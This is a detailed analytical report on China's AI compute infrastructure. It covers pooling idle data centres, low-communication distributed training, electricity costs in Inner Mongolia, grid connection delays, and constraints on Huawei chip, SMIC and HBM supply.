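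Pooling can help an idle centre that has good chips but no local customers, because a platform can find customers elsewhere. It will do little for a centre whose chips are too slow or whose software is too hard to use, because customers elsewhere will have the same problems with it. The NDRC seems to recognise this, since it has also tried to stop bad projects before they are built. In 2025 it barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects, and a person familiar with its plans told Reuters that new projects would need a purchase agreement and a minimum utilisation rate.

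### Why linked data centres are not one cluster

A platform can keep 100 data centres busy by giving each its own job. Training one large model across all of them is much harder, because their chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model.

In the standard method, each site holds a copy of the model and uses a different batch of text to calculate how every weight should change. The sites average these updates and apply the result before starting the next step, so all the copies stay identical.

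Take a model with 10^12 parameters, a trillion, and updates that use 2 bytes for each one. A full set of updates is 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. On a 400 Gbit/s link, sending it once takes:

**1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ 4 × 10^11 bits per second = 40 seconds**

How much a 40-second exchange slows training depends on how long the chips calculate between exchanges. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If each site processes 10 million tokens per step, a trillion-parameter model requires 6 × 10^19 operations at each site, which take 10,000 H100s 15 seconds at 40% utilisation. Two such sites would calculate for 15 seconds and then wait for 40, so their chips would be idle for almost three-quarters of the time. Sending the first updates while the chips are still calculating the rest would shorten each step, but not to less than 40 seconds.

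The example understates the network bottleneck in two ways. With many sites, the usual method of summing updates makes each site send nearly twice as much data, so the exchange takes closer to 80 seconds. Many of the largest models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which shortens the calculation but not the exchange.

More bandwidth would solve this part of the problem. Ten links of 400 Gbit/s would cut the exchange to 4 seconds, and the 2023 action plan already called for 400G and 800G optical networks. But in a typical H100 cluster every chip has its own 400 Gbit/s connection, so a 10,000-chip cluster has 10,000 of them. No operator is likely to provide that much bandwidth between Guizhou and Shanghai.

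Extra bandwidth doesn't reduce latency, the delay before the first bit arrives. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. That delay is trivial compared with a 40-second transfer, but it matters when a model is so large that engineers split each layer across several chips, which must then swap intermediate results hundreds of times for every batch. With 400 swaps at 5 milliseconds each, the chips would spend 2 seconds per batch waiting for signals. Engineers therefore keep this traffic inside one building, and preferably inside one server or rack.

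Some Chinese tests have come close to the minimum delay that physics allows. CAICT reports that China Telecom and Huawei reduced the delay for a training job to 1.1 milliseconds over about 100 kilometres. If that figure is for the round trip, the minimum is about 1 millisecond. They used RDMA, which lets one machine read a second machine's memory without involving the second machine's main processor.

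The director of a state-funded test network with 55,000 kilometres of fibre claimed that it joins computing centres up to 2,000 kilometres apart at 98% of a single centre's efficiency, according to Gizmodo (2025). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the model's size and how often the sites synchronised. For the two sites above, 98% efficiency would require about 33 minutes of calculation, or around 130 steps, between 40-second exchanges. That is possible with the methods described below but not with standard training. In another test, the same network carried 72 terabytes of telescope data in 1.6 hours, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). This works out at about 100 Gbit/s. At that speed, the trillion-parameter exchange would take 160 seconds.

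Pooling is also harder when centres use different chips. Some have Nvidia GPUs and use Nvidia's CUDA software, while others have Huawei's Ascend chips and use its CANN software. Tom's Hardware concludes that they can't form one seamless cloud. Moving a model between the two systems can mean rewriting a lot of code. Even when the code runs on both, the faster chips in a shared job have to wait for the slower ones at every step.

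Chen, the CAICT engineer, told Reuters that users would only have to state how much capacity they needed, without worrying about the underlying chips. That is quite realistic for users who buy answers from a finished model, because the provider has already adapted the model to its hardware, but it is still mostly an ambition for users with their own training code.

### Training that synchronises rarely

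The best reply to the 40-second problem is to exchange updates less often. Researchers introduced a method for this in 2023 called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, perhaps 100, without contacting the others. The sites then compare notes:

**combined change = average over all sites of (weights at the start − weights now)**

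A second algorithm, the "outer optimiser", updates the shared model using the combined change and some momentum from earlier rounds. This works much better than simply averaging the copies. Every site then resumes training from the new weights.

With the same link but 100 steps between exchanges, the two sites in the example would calculate for 1,500 seconds and exchange data for 40, so their chips would be working about 97% of the time.

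The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this effect on a small language model trained at two sites. Constant synchronisation took 200,000 gigabytes of traffic and gave a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 34.1. Synchronising every 128 steps cut traffic to 94 gigabytes but raised perplexity to 35.4, and synchronising every 512 steps cut traffic to 24 gigabytes but raised perplexity to 36.4. With four sites, however, synchronising every 128 steps did slightly better than constant synchronisation, so some of these differences may be noise.

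A model with low prediction error isn't necessarily useful. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) pointed out that researchers had rarely checked how models trained this way perform on practical tests after fine-tuning. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team reported comparable test results for standard training and its own version of the method, and found no harm to later training stages.

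Google's version also lets sites finish at different times. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down can rejoin later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year, some chip failed every 13 seconds. Standard training kept only 40% of the simulated capacity doing useful work, while dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%. The team physically used thousands of chips, so the simulation tests how the system copes with failures and is not evidence that anyone has trained a model on millions of chips.

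*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the method further by letting the copies agree only approximately. Its results are comparable to DiLoCo's, and in some cases nearly identical, with less waiting.

Several groups have trained models over the ordinary internet, which is a much harsher setting than a dedicated link between Chinese hubs. The largest of these runs probably produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the model as broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in central clusters, although its comparisons include LLaMA-2-70B, which dates from 2023. Earlier projects were smaller. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters, and Psyche Consilience has 40 billion.

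In July 2026, *Agora* (2026) described a different approach, in which each participant holds only part of the model and compresses the signals it sends to others by a factor of about 100. About 330 contributors, mostly using consumer GPUs, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/800 of the earlier estimate for GPT-4.

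These results are good evidence that scattered sites can train a serious model together, but they don't show that China's idle centres could train a leading one. Covenant-72B has about a fourteenth as many parameters as the trillion-parameter example. DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the entire model and the working data for training, which together typically take about 16 bytes per parameter. For a trillion parameters that is 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s, with no room left for the calculations themselves. A county data centre with a few dozen chips couldn't take part this way, but larger centres could if their owners agreed to reserve their chips for the same job for weeks or months.

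### Which jobs pooling helps

Pooling is most useful for inference. Each question to a chatbot is a separate small job that needs very little data and can go to any centre that has the model loaded. China Mobile's Hubei branch claims a delay of 10 milliseconds between Wuhan and all eight national hubs, which is negligible for an answer that takes several seconds. People's Daily reports that at a hospital in Jingzhou, also in Hubei, an AI system on the branch's network makes a first assessment of a CT scan in under 10 seconds.

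Inference is also a growing share of demand. CAICT says training large models accounts for over 70% of demand now and expects inference to reach that share in future. It also cites a forecast that inference would make up 72.6% of China's AI computing by 2025, so the change may have come sooner than CAICT suggests.

Fine-tuning and small training runs suit pooling because they fit inside one data centre. The customer needs a free group of chips of the right type and doesn't much care where they are. Batch work such as film rendering or processing a large archive is even more flexible, because it can wait until chips are free or electricity is cheap.

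Distance still rules out some inference. CAICT estimates that cloud gaming needs a delay below about 20 milliseconds, including the whole trip from the player's home. The government set 20 milliseconds as its target for East Data, West Computing by 2025, but a project manager told Reuters that many remote western centres missed it. MIIT now wants at least 75% of metropolitan areas to have access to computing within 1 millisecond by 2028, according to Yicai Global (2026). A signal can go only about 100 kilometres and back in that time, so meeting this target requires computing near the cities and does little to put idle chips in Gansu to use.

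Jobs with enormous amounts of data are also awkward to send to a distant data centre, since moving the data can take longer than processing them. A company in Lichuan, a mountain city in Hubei, solved this problem by building its satellite receiving station next to the local AI computing centre (Xiong, 2026, *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*).

Pooling helps least with training the largest models. It can free a big cluster for that training by moving smaller jobs elsewhere. But CAICT, although it has good reason to promote the network, considers clusters of 10,000 chips irreplaceable for training models with more than a trillion parameters.

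## What cheap electricity can and cannot make up for

Large AI clusters draw tens of megawatts day and night, so choosing where to build them also determines where a lot of electricity is used. Chinese officials call the joint planning of computing and electricity "computing-electricity coordination". Under this policy, companies build data centres beside western wind and solar farms, as in Zhongwei, sometimes with a dedicated power line.

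The policy is also meant to reduce the waste of wind and solar power. Western provinces often generate more of it than the grid can carry, so grid operators make the plants cut their output, which is known as curtailment. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* puts the solar curtailment rate at 6.6% in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier, and at 34% in Tibet. Data centres built near the plants can use some of the surplus.

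According to Damien Ma's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026), China's five-year energy plan, released in late June 2026, treats computing as an electrical load to connect to clean energy through "green direct connection". The previous plan listed data centres as "new infrastructure" and did not include this mechanism. Ma thinks Beijing also wants a home market for clean energy because its exports are causing resentment abroad.

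### Inner Mongolia's offer

Computing centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan ($0.048) per kilowatt-hour (kWh), all charges included, compared with 0.76–0.80 yuan around Beijing and in the Yangtze River Delta, which includes Shanghai. Global Times attributes these figures to a manager at China Mobile's cloud centre in Inner Mongolia. Other reported prices for Inner Mongolia range from 0.30 to 0.36 yuan.

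The region is also cold and fairly close to the capital. Xinhua reports that data centres there can use natural cooling for nearly ten months a year and that the network delay to Beijing is at most 5 milliseconds. Caixin Global (2026) gives a delay of 4 milliseconds for Ulanqab, which is 350 kilometres from Beijing. Light in fibre takes about 3.5 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, so the delay cannot get much shorter.

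Data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, an average draw of about 920 megawatts and 85% more than a year earlier. A manager at Alibaba Cloud, which runs nearly half of the city's data centres, told Caixin Global that training is moving west for cheap energy while inference is moving east to be near users. Most Chinese data centres are still in and around the big eastern cities, according to Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?*.

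### Calm nights and coal

Near Hohhot, the regional capital, the state power company Huadian runs a 360-megawatt wind and solar project that supplies the Horinger data-centre cluster over a dedicated line. The project produces its full 360 megawatts only in ideal weather. Global Times, citing Huadian, reports that it can deliver more than 700 million kWh a year, an average of about 80 megawatts. A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would need 876 million kWh a year. Further phases of 500 megawatts are due by the end of 2026.

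Even a much bigger plant would fall short on a calm night, so Horinger combines its direct supply with storage and the public grid. China Daily (2025) reports that the cluster's data centres used 1.22 billion kWh in the first quarter of 2025, with 84.57% coming from renewables. At that rate, the Huadian plant's yearly output would cover about a seventh of consumption, so most of the renewable power must have come from other sources, presumably over the grid. The quarterly average doesn't show which plants were running when the wind dropped.

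Running a data centre entirely off the grid is expensive. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, modelled American sites powered only by solar panels and batteries. For a 100,000-GPU centre in sunny West Texas, their cheapest solar design meets the full load in 99% of hours and costs 27 cents per kWh, more than five times Inner Mongolia's price. The worst five days of the year largely determine the cost, because the batteries have to last through them. A site in Colorado and a foggy one in California get nearly the same sunshine over a year, but power costs 21 cents per kWh at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one.

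These American figures don't transfer directly to China, where equipment costs differ and wind can supply power after dark. Still, a price of 5 cents for power around the clock almost certainly depends on a grid that also draws on other plants, and Inner Mongolia relies heavily on coal. Its wind and solar capacity overtook its coal capacity in 2024, but capacity measures what plants can produce at full output, which wind and solar plants seldom reach.

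China has told data centres to get 80% of their power from renewables by the end of the decade, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Data centres could meet that target without reducing coal use. Using wind power that would otherwise have gone to waste doesn't increase coal use, but if a data centre takes wind power that a factory was using, the factory may have to switch to coal. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University writes in the DigiChina forum that the national five-year plan extends the present pattern, in which clean electricity covers new demand but displaces little or no coal.

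### What the price gap is worth

Take a data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts, including cooling:

**100,000 kW × 8,760 hours = 876 million kWh a year**

The western price is 0.43 to 0.47 yuan per kWh lower, so the centre saves 377 to 412 million yuan a year, or roughly $55–60 million. If it drew 70% of its capacity on average, it would save 70% as much.

Some published figures imply larger savings. Caixin Global reports savings of 5 billion yuan a year for a 1-gigawatt centre, which would require an eastern price of about 0.9 yuan per kWh. Fortune (2026) quotes 25 cents per kWh for Beijing or Shanghai, more than twice the China Mobile manager's figure. The manager's figure is probably the better guide because it is specifically for computing centres.

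The same gap shows how inefficient a chip can be before its power bill exceeds that of a better chip in the east:

**power cost per operation = price per kWh × energy per operation**

A western centre can use up to 2.3 or 2.4 times as much energy per operation and still pay no more for power (0.76 and 0.80 divided by 0.33).

Huawei's leading AI system falls within that margin. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares the CloudMatrix384, which links 384 Huawei chips, with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs. Huawei's system draws about 600 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's, but does about twice the work, so it uses roughly twice the energy per operation. Its power bill in Inner Mongolia would be slightly lower than the Nvidia system's in Shanghai.

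At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, American electricity costs only 1.7 times as much as Inner Mongolia's, so the Nvidia system in the United States would still cost less to power for the same work.

Some provinces have also offered discounts tied to Chinese chips. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* cites a Financial Times report that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting the power bills of some large data centres by up to half. The cuts benefited ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Technology companies had complained to regulators that domestic chips used more power.

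Only centres that run on domestic chips qualify for the discount. The Financial Times put these chips at 30–50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to Wccftech. If that means 30–50% fewer operations per kWh, the same work takes 1.4 to 2 times as much energy, and halving the electricity price would cancel the added cost even at the upper end of that range. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* notes that the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. It is unclear whether the 0.33 yuan figure already includes such a discount.

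### A small part of a large bill

None of this changes the total cost of an AI data centre very much. Epoch AI modelled an American one with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, all of it Nvidia's. Building it takes $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. With that sum spread over the working lives of the servers and buildings, the centre costs $8.5 billion a year. Its equipment draws 71% of its rated power on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14%. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the power bill is:

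**1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year**

| | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Everything else (buildings, networking, maintenance, tax, staff) | $2.8 billion | 33% |

At Inner Mongolia's electricity price, the bill would fall to about $340 million, cutting the total cost by 3%. A 5% rise in server prices would cancel the saving.

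Other estimates also put electricity at a small part of the cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the capital cost of a 72-GPU Nvidia rack at $4.5 million and its electricity at $105,000 a year. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, analysts at Bernstein assumed a much higher electricity price, 15 cents per kWh, and still estimated that power for a gigawatt of capacity would cost only about $1.3 billion a year.

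Electricity can account for most of a computing centre's operating expenses but only a small share of its total cost, because operating expenses leave out the purchase of the chips. In Epoch AI's model, electricity makes up about two-thirds of operating costs but only 7% of the total. Chinese sources can give the impression that its share of the total is larger. For example, China Mobile's computing centre in Hohhot spent about 290 million yuan on electricity in 2025, more than 70% of its operating expenses, according to a promotional release cited by The Next Web.

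ChinaTalk's comparison puts the two countries side by side. It costs a 400-megawatt site in each over three years, one full of Nvidia systems and the other full of Huawei's. Its speeds are for 16-bit training and allow for the time that chips spend waiting for data from memory. The last two rows follow from its figures:

| | United States, Nvidia | China, Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
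| Hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.16 billion |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Staff | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Usable speed | 248 EFLOPS | 128 EFLOPS |
| **Total cost** | **$10.4 billion** | **$6.9 billion** |
| **Cost per usable EFLOPS** | **$42 million** | **$54 million** |

The Chinese site is a third cheaper but does about half as much computing. Even with free electricity, it would cost $52 million per EFLOPS. These figures are rough because neither Huawei nor Nvidia publishes its prices, and because they rely on an assumption about how severely memory limits the chips' performance. Still, electricity would matter much only if the hardware price were badly wrong.

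China could make up the difference in speed by building a bigger site. To match the American one, it would need about 1,010 Huawei systems, which would draw around 600 megawatts instead of 312. Finding another 300 megawatts in Inner Mongolia is quite feasible. But the site would also need nearly 390,000 Huawei chips, compared with 155,000 Nvidia chips at the American site, and cheap electricity doesn't help China make more chips.

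In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab with room for up to a million AI chips and plans for more than 2 gigawatts of power. The Next Web reports that Envision has not named the chips or disclosed how much of the campus is drawing power.

### Connecting to the grid

Getting power quickly may be worth more than getting it cheaply. Newkirk and colleagues value an H100 at its rental price of $2.40 an hour. At that rate, a company that left 100,000 of them idle for a year would lose $2.1 billion. The electricity to run them for that year would cost less than $100 million at Epoch AI's price. A year's delay would therefore cost more than twenty years of electricity, although the company would lose less if it could use the chips elsewhere in the meantime.

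David Fishman, an electricity specialist at the consultancy Lantau Group, calls grid connection "a non-issue in China" for new data centres, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Data centres also use a small share of its electricity, with forecasts for 2030 ranging from 2% to 5.3% of national demand. The Alibaba Cloud manager says construction takes 6–12 months in China and 12–24 in the United States, and that a modular centre in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days. He has an interest in promoting the site, and neither he nor Fishman gives a measured waiting time for a connection.

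American waits for a grid connection are better documented, mostly for power plants. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). The grid operator first simulates what a new project would do to the network at peak demand, then works out which lines or transformers need upgrading and how much the developer must pay. If a developer drops out, the operator may have to repeat the studies for projects further back in the queue.

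Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000, because they filed many of them speculatively or for several sites at once. In October 2025, data centres seeking a connection to the main Texas grid would have needed 143.5 gigawatts, while the grid's record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. Much of the data centre capacity in that queue will never be built. Newkirk and colleagues assume waits of 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state, but they too base these on queues for power plants, so the figures are only a rough guide for data centres.

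Some companies generate their own power instead of waiting for a larger grid connection. When Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site. New turbines now have waiting lists of four to seven years. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a solar and battery plant could be ready in two. Once they count the value of lost computing time, solar and batteries become the cheapest option in 85% of American locations, even though the power itself is expensive. If gas plants could be ready in three years, the share would fall to 55%.

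### Is China's power advantage decisive?

Musk thinks electricity is the limiting factor for AI. In January 2026 he predicted that companies would soon be making "more chips than we can turn on — except for China". Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Bloomberg that power, rather than chips, limits how fast American AI developers can move. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 44 gigawatts short of power between 2025 and 2028. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, more than three times what all the world's data centres will need.

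Some conclude that China will win. Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies told Fortune that China "basically has unlimited access to cheap energy" and called the country the big winner. China Daily (2026) presents cheap power as a strategic counterweight to American chip controls and cites Lin Boqiang, a Chinese energy scholar, on using it for data centres and research.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) makes the fullest case against this view. American electricity supply stayed flat for decades mainly because demand did, so the lack of growth is poor evidence that the country can't build more. On a fairly aggressive assumption, American AI will need 100 gigawatts by 2030. Two turbine makers plan to produce more than 200 gigawatts of capacity by then, though only part of that will go to American data centres. The existing grid also has spare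 capacity outside peak hours. One study found that it could support another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made at the busiest times. Epoch AI concludes that getting power will delay American projects by months rather than years, and that companies already spending about ten times as much on chips as on power will pay extra to get it.

Epoch AI's estimate of "months" looks optimistic for a company that needs a new gas plant or an ordinary grid connection, given the waiting lists for turbines. It is more plausible for a company that will pay for solar and batteries, because a two-year wait adds a year or less to the 12–24 months an American data centre may take anyway. The estimate also depends on arrangements that few operators have tried at scale, as Epoch AI acknowledges for the off-peak scheme.

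The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because chips and power are no use without each other:

**chips running = the smaller of (chips available) and (power available ÷ power per chip)**

A country with 100,000 chips that need 1.5 kilowatts each can use 150 megawatts to run them. Raising its supply to 1,000 megawatts would not let it run any more chips. So even if Musk is right that America is short of power, China's surplus may not add to its computing capacity. The surplus would become a large advantage if China had plenty of chips, since it could probably switch them on sooner than American companies.

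Spending so far suggests that chips are what holds China back. Goldman Sachs estimates that the leading American cloud companies have outspent the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by roughly eight to one, although Damien Ma suggests that Chinese firms also spend less because they can use state-backed data centres. A Reuters commentary calls the panic over China's electricity overblown and interprets the country's slower build-out as a sign that American chip controls still constrain it. But it also says that a long power shortage in the United States could help China by giving Chinese chipmakers time to catch up.

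## The supply of chips that limits the build-out

Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI chips within China in 2025, or 41% of the roughly 4 million sold there. The count comes from the research firm IDC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Huawei shipped about 812,000, Alibaba's chip company T-Head 256,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the chip designer Cambricon 116,000 each. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, more than all the Chinese companies combined.

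Chinese-branded chips can contain foreign-made parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had bought some of the silicon through a shell company and stockpiled memory before US controls took effect. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei's output will depend mainly on what Chinese factories can make and what Huawei can smuggle.

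### Designing for the available factories

Chinese companies can design capable AI chips, but they have to design them for the factories they can use. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), each about 665 square millimetres. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and its total processing performance is about a third lower. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies so that more of them would work.

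A factory prints many dies on one silicon wafer, and a single defect can ruin a die. The share that work is called the yield, and it falls exponentially as dies get bigger:

**yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)**

In one example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² phone chip work. At the same defect density, about 35% of 400 mm² dies and 18% of 665 mm² dies would work. More 400 mm² dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get more than three times as many working dies per wafer at that size as at 665 mm².

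Software is a weaker point than the circuits. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers often describe CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei gave up some of the scarce die area on its 950 chip to support CUDA's style of programming.

### Processors without the best lithography

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of the processor dies. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC therefore uses older machines, which use light of a longer wavelength and can't print the finest features in one pass. It prints them in several passes, which takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error.

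SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay at roughly two to one until 2030.

Estimates of SMIC's yields vary a lot. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by IFP, an American think tank that opposes such sales, cites reports of 5–20% for Ascend chips and puts Nvidia's yields at 60–80%. Blablová and Rahman say SMIC's reported yields are below 50%, against 90% for TSMC on the same class of process. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips.

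Huawei also has to compete for wafers. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than four times its 2025 shipments, and Tom's Hardware points out that SMIC would have to take the capacity from other important customers. Phone chips need the same production lines. But SMIC's advanced capacity is growing. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimates that it will rise from about 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories.

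### Memory and packaging

An AI chip has to read a model's weights from memory over and over. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes this fast by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the processor, where thousands of tiny wires connect the two.

Stacking memory chips is hard because an error in any layer can ruin the whole stack. If a maker adds each of eight layers correctly 95% of the time, about 66% of its stacks will work. If it succeeds 85% of the time, only about 27% will. (These per-layer rates are illustrative.) The maker also has to drill connections through the silicon, get rid of the heat and test the finished stack, as Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* explains.

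CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is trying to learn how to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In October 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that only 20–30% of CXMT's newest HBM worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In testing, the working stacks performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT planned to start limited production anyway, because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory elsewhere.

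Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, which draws on company results from late October, concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT is earning record profits from ordinary memory, with a gross margin of almost 85% in its main business. It can't use the same wafers for both ordinary memory and HBM, so it has a commercial reason to shift slowly unless the state or its customers make the move worthwhile.

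In packaging, a factory mounts the processor dies and memory on a shared base and connects them. China is relatively strong in this step because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience and export controls leave out many of the tools. But packaging comes late, when the parts are already expensive, and one failure can waste working processors and memory. The risk will grow if Huawei sticks to its plan to quadruple performance per chip by 2028. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%, so Huawei will need bigger dies, more dies in each package, or both.

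### Why analysts blame memory

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than SMIC's output, now limited production of Huawei's Ascend chips. They expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, but forecast total Ascend shipments of only 805,000. China had acquired about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, 7 million of them from Samsung in the month between the announcement of US memory controls and their enforcement. At eight stacks per chip, the 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

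For 2026, they expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Their conclusion holds even if SMIC's yields are much worse than they assumed. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. At 12.5%, the average yield that IFP uses, ten work, which is enough for five chips. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend chips, a third of its advanced capacity, Huawei would have dies for 1.2 million 910Cs a year. That is at least four times as many as Patel and colleagues thought Chinese memory could support.

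The processor problem may not be solved, however. IFP observed in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC silicon, and that estimates of Chinese production generally came from models of factory capacity. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that Huawei's decision to follow the 910C with a slower chip may be a sign of trouble at SMIC.

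Huawei also worked around part of the memory shortage. Epoch AI believes that the 950PR, one version of the Ascend 950, uses a cheaper and slower type of memory that CXMT already mass-produces. However, Tom's Hardware lists the chip as having HBM, and Huawei hasn't named the memory's manufacturer. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei sells it for "prefill", the stage in which a model processes a user's question, which requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte read. The other version, the 950DT, has faster memory for generating the answer, when the chip has to reread the model's weights for every new token.

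Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. They were probably right about the memory shortage, but they underestimated how many chips Huawei would sell despite it.

Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to shift by 2028. It splits Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two parts, the amount of usable memory and the computing speed that each company pairs with a gigabyte of it:

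| | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Nvidia's lead in speed per gigabyte | Combined lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

More memory would help Huawei a great deal, but its processors would still be slow. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030, which is only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

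### How much Huawei will make in 2026

IFP puts Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents, compared with 6.89 million for American companies. Both ends of the range come from forecasts made in 2025, but Feith (2026) still repeated these figures to a US Senate committee in June, in *AI and the American Dream*.

The low estimate of Huawei's output is SemiAnalysis's forecast of about 300,000 910C chips, limited by memory. The high estimate comes from people familiar with Huawei's plans, who told Bloomberg that the company would make up to 1.6 million dies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Each 910C needs two dies, so that is enough for up to 800,000 chips. IFP treats five 910Cs as equal to one B300, so 800,000 would equal 160,000 B300s.

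Epoch AI's newer estimate starts from the memory available for each model:

- 750,000 950PRs with slower memory
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

The total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The smuggling figures are speculative, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may also be too high, given how little HBM Chinese factories were making in the autumn.

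McGuire works from assumptions about growth instead. In his median case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s. His high case is double that. His high case for 2025 was 800,000 chips, which he considered very aggressive, but IDC later counted slightly more.

To compare the estimates, the table below uses Epoch AI's values of 0.76 H100e for a 910C and 0.5 H100e for a 950. At IFP's ratio of five 910Cs to one B300, a B300 is worth about 3.8 H100e.

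| Estimate for Huawei in 2026 | Chips | H100e | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, low end | about 300,000 | about 240,000 | Chinese HBM supply |
| IFP, high end | up to 800,000 | about 610,000 | Reported company plans |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | about 630,000 | Assumed growth |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | Memory from all sources |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | about 1.3 million | Assumed growth |

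Epoch AI's figure equals about 230,000 B300-equivalents, well above IFP's range. It is probably the best of these estimates because it includes the 950PR, which makes up half of the expected chips. The figure is still less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia alone.

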